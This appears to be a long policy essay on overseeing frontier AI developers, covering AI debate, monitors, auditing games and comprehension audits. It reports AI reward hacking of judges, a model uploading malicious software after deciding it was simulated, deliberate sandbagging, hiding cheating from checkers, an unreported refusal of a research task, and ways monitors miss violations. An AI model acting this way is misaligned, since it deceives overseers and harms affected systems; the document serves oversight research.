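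In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the model also played a critic that received a higher reward if the judge rejected the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held up. Training on the true answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

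The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, even though a longer explanation might sometimes have helped. They think this kind of exploitation probably happens by default.

This was a research experiment, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production, though some may be doing so without disclosing it. The paper also argues that the volume of AI work may overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to follow. Debate reduces the reading needed to settle one dispute, but someone still has to decide which of a million outputs to debate.

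### Arguments nobody can pin down

The one-step check fails if the honest side can't find the faulty step. Michael and colleagues recount that Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in 2020, when they had people debate tricky physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small parts. Both sides knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say with confidence where the mistake was. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

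Suppose a dishonest debater makes a 100-step argument with one wrong step, and the honest debater has to guess which step it is. The guess will be right 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge checks a sound step and rules for the dishonest debater. The judge also can't assume that an argument nobody can refute is a trick, because a correct argument of the same length looks the same.

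In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. The prover breaks its claim into parts, and the estimator gives the probability that each part is right, instead of having to name the wrong one. An estimator who thinks that each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, would put the chance that every step is right at only 37%. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, credits this protocol with progress on the problem.

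Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, where a quotation from the story often settled the point. A safety case for an AI model is more like the physics arguments, because it has dozens of linked claims and a quotation can settle few of them. A regulator could treat a claim as unproven unless the developer can positively support it. This protects the regulator from clever arguments but gives up much of the power of debate, in which a claim gains credibility when an opponent fails to refute it.

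Another proposal is a chain of judges, in which a weak AI that people trust supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises one stronger still. In 2025 Engels and colleagues studied this nested oversight in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding a security hole in code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

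### True statements that mislead

Debate is meant to lead the judge to the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) shows that a debater can do this and still pursue another aim. Usually many arguments would win, so the debater can choose the ones that also promote some other idea. For example, an AI arguing truthfully that its developer's model is safe could pick the evidence that also makes a competitor's model look dangerous.

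They demonstrated this in a mathematical model. One debater reports a long series of probabilities, the other can challenge any of them, and the judge checks only the one in dispute. Because the judge has to tolerate small errors, a debater can shift every number slightly in one direction without any single number being wrong enough to lose the debate. The information these shifts carry about a hidden subject can grow with each round. Their partial remedy is to compare many rounds at once and look for a consistent shift in one direction. The model measures what the transcript reveals, but it does not establish whether a human reader would be misled.

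Audit reports allow the same freedom. Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research "not yet by a factor of 2". An opponent looking for a false sentence would have found nothing to object to, but a reviewer who checked whether every rounding and omission favoured the developer might have noticed a problem.

A second September paper, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, returns to a single expert and bases the verdict only on the judge's checks, not on how persuasive the AI's explanations are. The judge accepts a claim once it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if it fails one or time runs out first. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says.

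Suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time and the person doing it makes a mistake 2% of the time. If every mistake gives the wrong result, requiring a claim to pass five checks would let through about 3% of false claims and accept 90% of true ones. Requiring ten would let through only 0.1% of false claims but reject nearly one true claim in five. Making each check easier to do correctly may therefore be more useful than adding checks.

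In the paper's example, a conference organiser checks a schedule by picking requirements at random and looking for conflicts. If there are 1,000 requirements and one conflict, the organiser would have to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. An opponent who had read the schedule could point to the conflict immediately, but with a single expert the judge has to search for it. The paper also reports tests of the method with an AI as the judge. The answers this judge accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

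### Debates and audits compared

The table compares debate experiments with the usual arrangement for auditing a frontier AI developer.

| | Debate between AIs | Typical AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | The researchers, who usually use the same model on both sides | The developer, or a regulator with few candidates |
| Do the experts oppose each other? | Yes, one wins only if the other loses | Rarely, and both may want to keep the developer's goodwill |
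| Can the judge ask again cheaply? | Yes, thousands of times, with the sides swapped | No, a single assessment can take months |
| What does lying cost? | A debater caught in a lie usually loses, and in training it loses reward | Reputation or a fine, if anyone finds out |
| Can the judge verify a step? | Yes in theory, and in some experiments software confirms quotations | Often not, because the evidence is confidential |

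Because these experiments are easy to repeat, researchers can measure how often the judge is right, which no audit allows. Regulators could test their own staff in a similar way, using old cases where the facts later became clear. They could commission a persuasive report for the wrong conclusion in half of the cases and count how often it convinces the staff. If human consultants could deceive attentive judges about a short story 40% of the time, a regulator has reason to measure how often its own staff are deceived before relying on a developer's presentation.

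The weak penalty for lying in audits is harder to change. An AI debater has no career, savings or future clients to protect, so it can be trained to care only about its reward for the present debate. An evaluator has to weigh giving an honest report against the risk of losing years of access. Paying auditors for accuracy, as Gujarat did, makes an audit more like a debate, but it requires someone who can tell which reports are accurate.

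### A funded opponent

A regulator could pay a second evaluator to argue against the developer's safety case. This evaluator would have the same access as the first and would not need the developer's approval. Anthropic's stress-testing team has already written a critique of one of the company's risk reports, but that team works for Anthropic.

The courtroom is the oldest version of this system, and Michael and colleagues list its critics' objections. The more skilful advocate may win regardless of the facts. One side may have far more money, as American prosecutors often do. Lawyers withhold evidence to surprise each other, and trials can become so slow and expensive that people settle even when they are in the right. Some countries instead have a neutral magistrate gather the evidence. A regulator would normally want its evaluator to play that role, and an opponent is most useful when the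 regulator doubts the evaluator's neutrality or ability.

The experiments suggest how to limit these problems. A single written critique might be enough, so the regulator may not need to hold a long hearing. It should limit the critique's length, because the critic in Google's training experiment won by writing more. It should make the developer commit to its claims first, as the liar had to in the digit experiment. And it should pay only for objections that its own staff have confirmed, to discourage exaggerated ones.

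In the invented case, the opponent would attack the claim that the search tool catches 90% of violations. It could search the unflagged transcripts by another method and bring the regulator's staff five real violations that the tool missed, which the staff could read in an hour. This would prove that the tool misses some violations, which the developer had admitted, but not that it misses half. To dispute a rate, the two sides need to agree on a random sample, or go through the halving procedure after both have examined everything. Opponents are therefore best at attacking claims that one counterexample can overturn, such as a claim that the model never uses a password it happens to find.

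An opponent also can't point out a flaw that both sides miss, and two copies of one model may miss many of the same flaws.

### Evidence the other side cannot reach

Debate theory assumes that both sides have access to the evidence and that the judge can see the disputed part. Irving and colleagues noted that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Unlike debaters in an experiment, companies own the evidence and can decide who sees it.

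Suppose the developer gives the opponent 35,000 of the 40,000 transcripts, and all the violations missing from the developer's count are in the other 5,000. The opponent would find nothing wrong in the transcripts it read. It might suspect the withheld ones, but it could only guess which part of the count to dispute, and the judge could not settle the dispute without seeing those transcripts. The developer would win, although an opponent with full access would have beaten it easily.

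A rule from the courts and accounting would help here. If one side won't produce the disputed item, the judge decides the point against that side. A cryptographic commitment to the full set of transcripts would make the rule enforceable. If the material is secret for good reason, the developer could show the disputed transcript only to the regulator's staff.

The rule can't help with evidence the opponent has no reason to suspect exists, such as tests of an internal model that nobody outside the company has heard of. Finding such evidence takes legal powers to inspect and employees who are free to speak. Auditors and regulators have long needed both, but debate researchers have not had to consider them. In the story experiments, both debaters could read every page. Researchers could let the dishonest debater remove some pages from the honest debater's copy and measure how much of the advantage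 of debate remains.

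## What changes when the intermediary is itself an AI?

Developers now produce far more evidence than people can read, so AI models do much of an intermediary's work. They search transcripts and run tests, and in one case a model reviewed its own developer's safety report. An AI intermediary is cheap, reads quickly and can repeat its work on request. But it may be the same model as the system it checks, or a different model with the same weaknesses.

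### Where AI already does the checking

Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how it monitors its staff's use of AI agents. One Claude model reads what the most common types of agent write. Another reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might take an action with real consequences. A second stage filters out likely false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers read about 50 cases a week.

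The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. An overseer who knew only how well the first stage performed would therefore be too confident. If the first stage caught 90% of violations and the filter kept 40% of those, the researchers would see only 36% of all violations.

Some AI systems check their own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that asks Claude after each reply whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should look at it. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.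 But the 78% measures agreement with another AI, so it doesn't account for misuse that both overlook.

AI also searches old records after a safeguard has failed. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the models' conversations with about 50,000 contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude Sonnet 5 later read everything the contractors had written in about 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

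People therefore read 92 transcripts, and the conclusion about the others depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises a dangerous request. Reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges would hardly help, because if 100 of the 133 million were dangerous, staff would have to read about four million to have a 95% chance of finding one. They would learn more by writing 300 dangerous conversations, mixing them in and counting how many the model flagged, much as Rahman's restaurant owner tests her employee. If it flagged 90%, they would know its detection rate for such conversations to within about four percentage points, though real misuse might be harder to spot.

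### What an AI search can miss

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows two ways an AI intermediary can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began looking after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face.

The AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which did not include the set containing the fourth incident. Even a model that was better at recognising break-ins would not have found that incident without being given that set.

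The wider search of 481 million transcripts reduced this risk by starting with almost everything. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

The other failure was an error of judgement. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The monitors that read models' written reasoning would have missed the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and 15 real systems installed it. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to judge that nobody was being harmed. Other safeguards, including classifiers that block cyberattacks, would have stopped the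 attack.

A further experiment suggests a partial remedy. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier reasoning, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Two copies of a model can therefore disagree if they have read different things. A monitor might do better if it judged what an agent did before reading the agent's explanation.

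Monitors that depend on written reasoning may also become less reliable over time, because a model may learn to write reasoning that pleases graders if they see it during training. Anthropic found that it had accidentally let graders see this reasoning in 5.1% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% of those for Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, the company believes this substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning.

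An AI can also leave part of a job undone without telling anyone. In a safety experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but would not invent new ones, and staff found out only three days later, when someone read its notebook. There may have been good reasons to refuse, but an overseer needs to be told about a refusal.

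### Claude reviews a report about Claude

For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the section on models acting against their developer's intentions. Mythos 5 was one of the models the section assessed. The instance could search internal Slack channels, documents and code, and was asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes.

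Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest, and judged the section candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into that data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version.

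Claude also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic published the report despite the criticisms, which it called fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

Claude could compare the report with the company's records, while METR's reviewers of the same section, Jurkovic and colleagues, had only the report. METR was much more independent, although Anthropic had the right to veto or redact its review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Claude and METR both thought that material missing from the public version mattered, and their agreement is more persuasive than either opinion alone.

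Criticism from a reviewer with a reason to be lenient can be strong evidence. Suppose such a reviewer objects to 20% of misleading reports and 2% of faithful ones. An objection is ten times as likely if the report is misleading, but a clean review is only about 1.2 times as likely if the report is faithful. Claude's criticisms should therefore count for more than its overall approval, unless it finds similar faults in every document it checks.

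Anthropic could test the reviewer by removing any mention of a known failure from one draft, leaving another draft complete, and having Claude review each one hundreds of times. A human team could not repeat a review that often without remembering its earlier attempts.

Because AI reviews cost little to repeat, a developer can also more easily keep running them until one is favourable. If a reviewer gave a favourable opinion one time in five, a developer that ran it ten times would have an 89% chance of getting at least one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and the criticisms it published make it less likely. But an overseer who relies on AI reviews should require the developer to commit in advance to the model, the instructions and the number of runs, and to publish every result.

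### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Using a model from another company helps an overseer avoid shared blind spots less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

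*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how alike different models' mistakes were, after allowing for the models' accuracy. When AI models judged other models' answers, they favoured models that made mistakes like their own. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable. A developer that replaces both its product and its monitor with better models could therefore make the monitor's checks less independent.

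Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a later study of nine AI judges from seven model families, which found that the judges' votes were equivalent to only about two independent votes. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite a score of 0.52 for GPT-4's bias towards its own writing, where zero means no favouritism.

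These studies concern test questions and judgements of text, so the correlation may be higher or lower when models audit each other. The figures still suggest that a regulator should not treat nine AI approvals as nine independent opinions. After the second or third model, the regulator would probably gain more from a different kind of check than from another model. A person could read the cases on which the models disagree, or ordinary software could compare an agent's claims with a bank's records.

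### Three kinds of independence

Financial auditors usually ask whether a person has ties to the client. For audits that involve AI agents, Ghanem and Al-Bander ask two more questions and grade each answer from 0 to 3. The table also applies their criteria to Claude's review of the risk report.

| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 | Claude's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The auditee reviews itself | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access rights | 0, because Anthropic ran it |
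| Which components does the auditor share with the system? | The same model | None, for example when a person repeats the check | 0, because Mythos 5 assessed itself |
| Who could have altered the evidence? | The AI agent, because the evidence is its own account | Not even the provider, because attested hardware or a proof produced the record | 1, because Anthropic controlled the records |

Components include the model family, the training data used for alignment, the software tools, the safety filters and the computers the system runs on. Two agents from different companies might share a weakness because they use the same software to read files. If an auditor doesn't know whether it shares a component, it cannot claim to be independent with respect to that component.

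An audit's overall grade is its lowest grade on the three questions. Suppose a regulator appoints and pays the auditor (grade 3) and the evidence comes from attested hardware (grade 3), but the auditor runs the same model as the system it audits (grade 0). The overall grade is 0, rather than the average of 2, because the same trick could fool both the system and the auditor. This rule stops an auditee from making up for a serious weakness by spending more on something else.

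The overall grade can also hide large differences in independence. METR's review of the risk report would get a 1 at most, because Anthropic wrote the only document METR used. That is just one grade above Claude's review, although METR's people were far more independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander have auditors report all three grades, and an overseer should look at each one to see what needs fixing.

The estimate that a conventional internal audit reveals only 5.9% of the missed faults it could in principle detect comes almost entirely from two assumed numbers. If 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, the second can catch at most about 10% of what the first missed. If the internal team then reports only 60% of what the second agent finds, the audit reveals about 6% of the missed faults.

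Ghanem and Al-Bander did not measure either number in a real audit. If only half the misses had a common cause, the same calculation would give somewhat under 30%. A regulator should therefore not cite the 5.9% as the success rate of internal audits.

### Auditing games

Researchers can replace such assumptions with measurements by running an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw in a model and auditors try to find it. In the game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of the four human teams discovered the model's hidden objective.

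Anthropic then tested AI auditors on the same kind of problem in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025). An agent that could question the model and examine its internals found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. When another agent compared findings from many investigations and followed up the most promising ones, the success rate rose to 42%.

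Running an auditor repeatedly helps only if someone can tell which answer is right. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct answer, but the overseer would still have to choose among ten reports. False alarms matter for the same reason. An auditor that accused every model of hiding something would find every planted flaw, but the overseer could not use its reports to tell which models were flawed.

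*AuditBench* (2026) extended these tests to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly opposing AI regulation. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help an AI auditor, which might not use them or might misread the results. How often the auditor found the hidden behaviour also depended heavily on how researchers had planted it. The success rate in one game may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

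Human auditing teams also fail sometimes. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to deliberately underperform on capability tests. A second team could not reliably distinguish these models from ones that were simply weak.

A model can also suppress or hide a planted flaw when it knows what the auditor is looking for. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. Mowshowitz notes that the model cheated much less when the instructions described the task as a test for cheating. When told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done.

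The harder question is whether auditors who can find planted flaws can also find flaws that nobody planted. The break-ins at Anthropic are a discouraging example. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. Once Anthropic knew to create that situation, the flaw was easy to detect. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

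AI agents might help auditors most here, because they can try many more situations than people can. The success rates also date from 2025, and newer agents may do much better. But the models they audit have improved too, and auditors can't tell whether the agents or the models have improved faster without repeating the game with current models on both sides.

### Do people still understand the work?

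A company that uses AI to write its code, run its experiments and check the results may find that nobody on its staff can explain them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield (October 2026), proposes audits to test for this. It cites reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that Claude leads 26% of its research and development work. In that work, Claude does most of the task from a general request and a person supervises and approves the output, but the person can approve it without understanding it.

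In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The people responsible then explain it without help from AI, as in an oral exam for a doctorate. They need to thoroughly understand how the work was designed and carried out and how it behaves, and to know the results well. This knowledge can be spread across several people, as long as someone understands each important part.

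If they fail, they must stop developing that work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. They can appeal. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release models, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. The audits need to cover only a sample. If 10% of a company's projects had nobody who understood them, auditing 29 projects at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those.

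The proposal offers some evidence that human attention is not keeping up with code written using AI. In leading open-source AI projects, people are producing more code with AI, and reviewers are writing fewer comments per line. Fewer comments could also mean the code has improved or reviewers are using other tools, so this is only indirect evidence about understanding. An older experiment found that people check automated advice more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions, which suggests the audits might help even teams that aren't selected.

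One objection to the examination is that staff could have an AI coach them, and might repeat its explanation without noticing a mistake in it. Auditors could make this harder by giving little notice and asking what would happen if some part of the work were changed. Even someone who understands a program well can miss a fault that an AI has hidden in it, so a pass would not show that the work is safe.

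Under the proposal, staff do not have to explain what happens inside a model or why it behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can. This limit is reasonable, but a hidden objective would be in the part that staff do not have to explain. A team could therefore pass by explaining its training process very well, even if it does not understand the model it trained.

Human understanding may also be the wrong standard for some work. A computer can check a mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to read. Anthropic relied on this kind of checking for parts of FlashProve. People then need to understand the statement being proved and trust the checker, but they don't need to understand every step. Most AI research has no exact statement of what counts as correct, so this objection applies to only part of it.

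The delay could be the largest obstacle. A company that stops to study its own work may fall behind one that does not, so few are likely to accept binding audits unless their competitors do too. An auditor embedded in the company would also depend on its goodwill, as METR does. Any pass mark will be somewhat arbitrary. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that the proposal cites, one warned that limits on automated research become less related to the danger as they become more concrete.

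A regulator could begin with a narrower version and examine only the people who run a developer's AI monitors. These people should be able to say which records the monitor reads, how often it misses a planted violation and what the later filters discard. In the invented case, the analysts could have given a miss rate only for violations they had written themselves, and the regulator's staff would have learned that before writing the minister's briefing.
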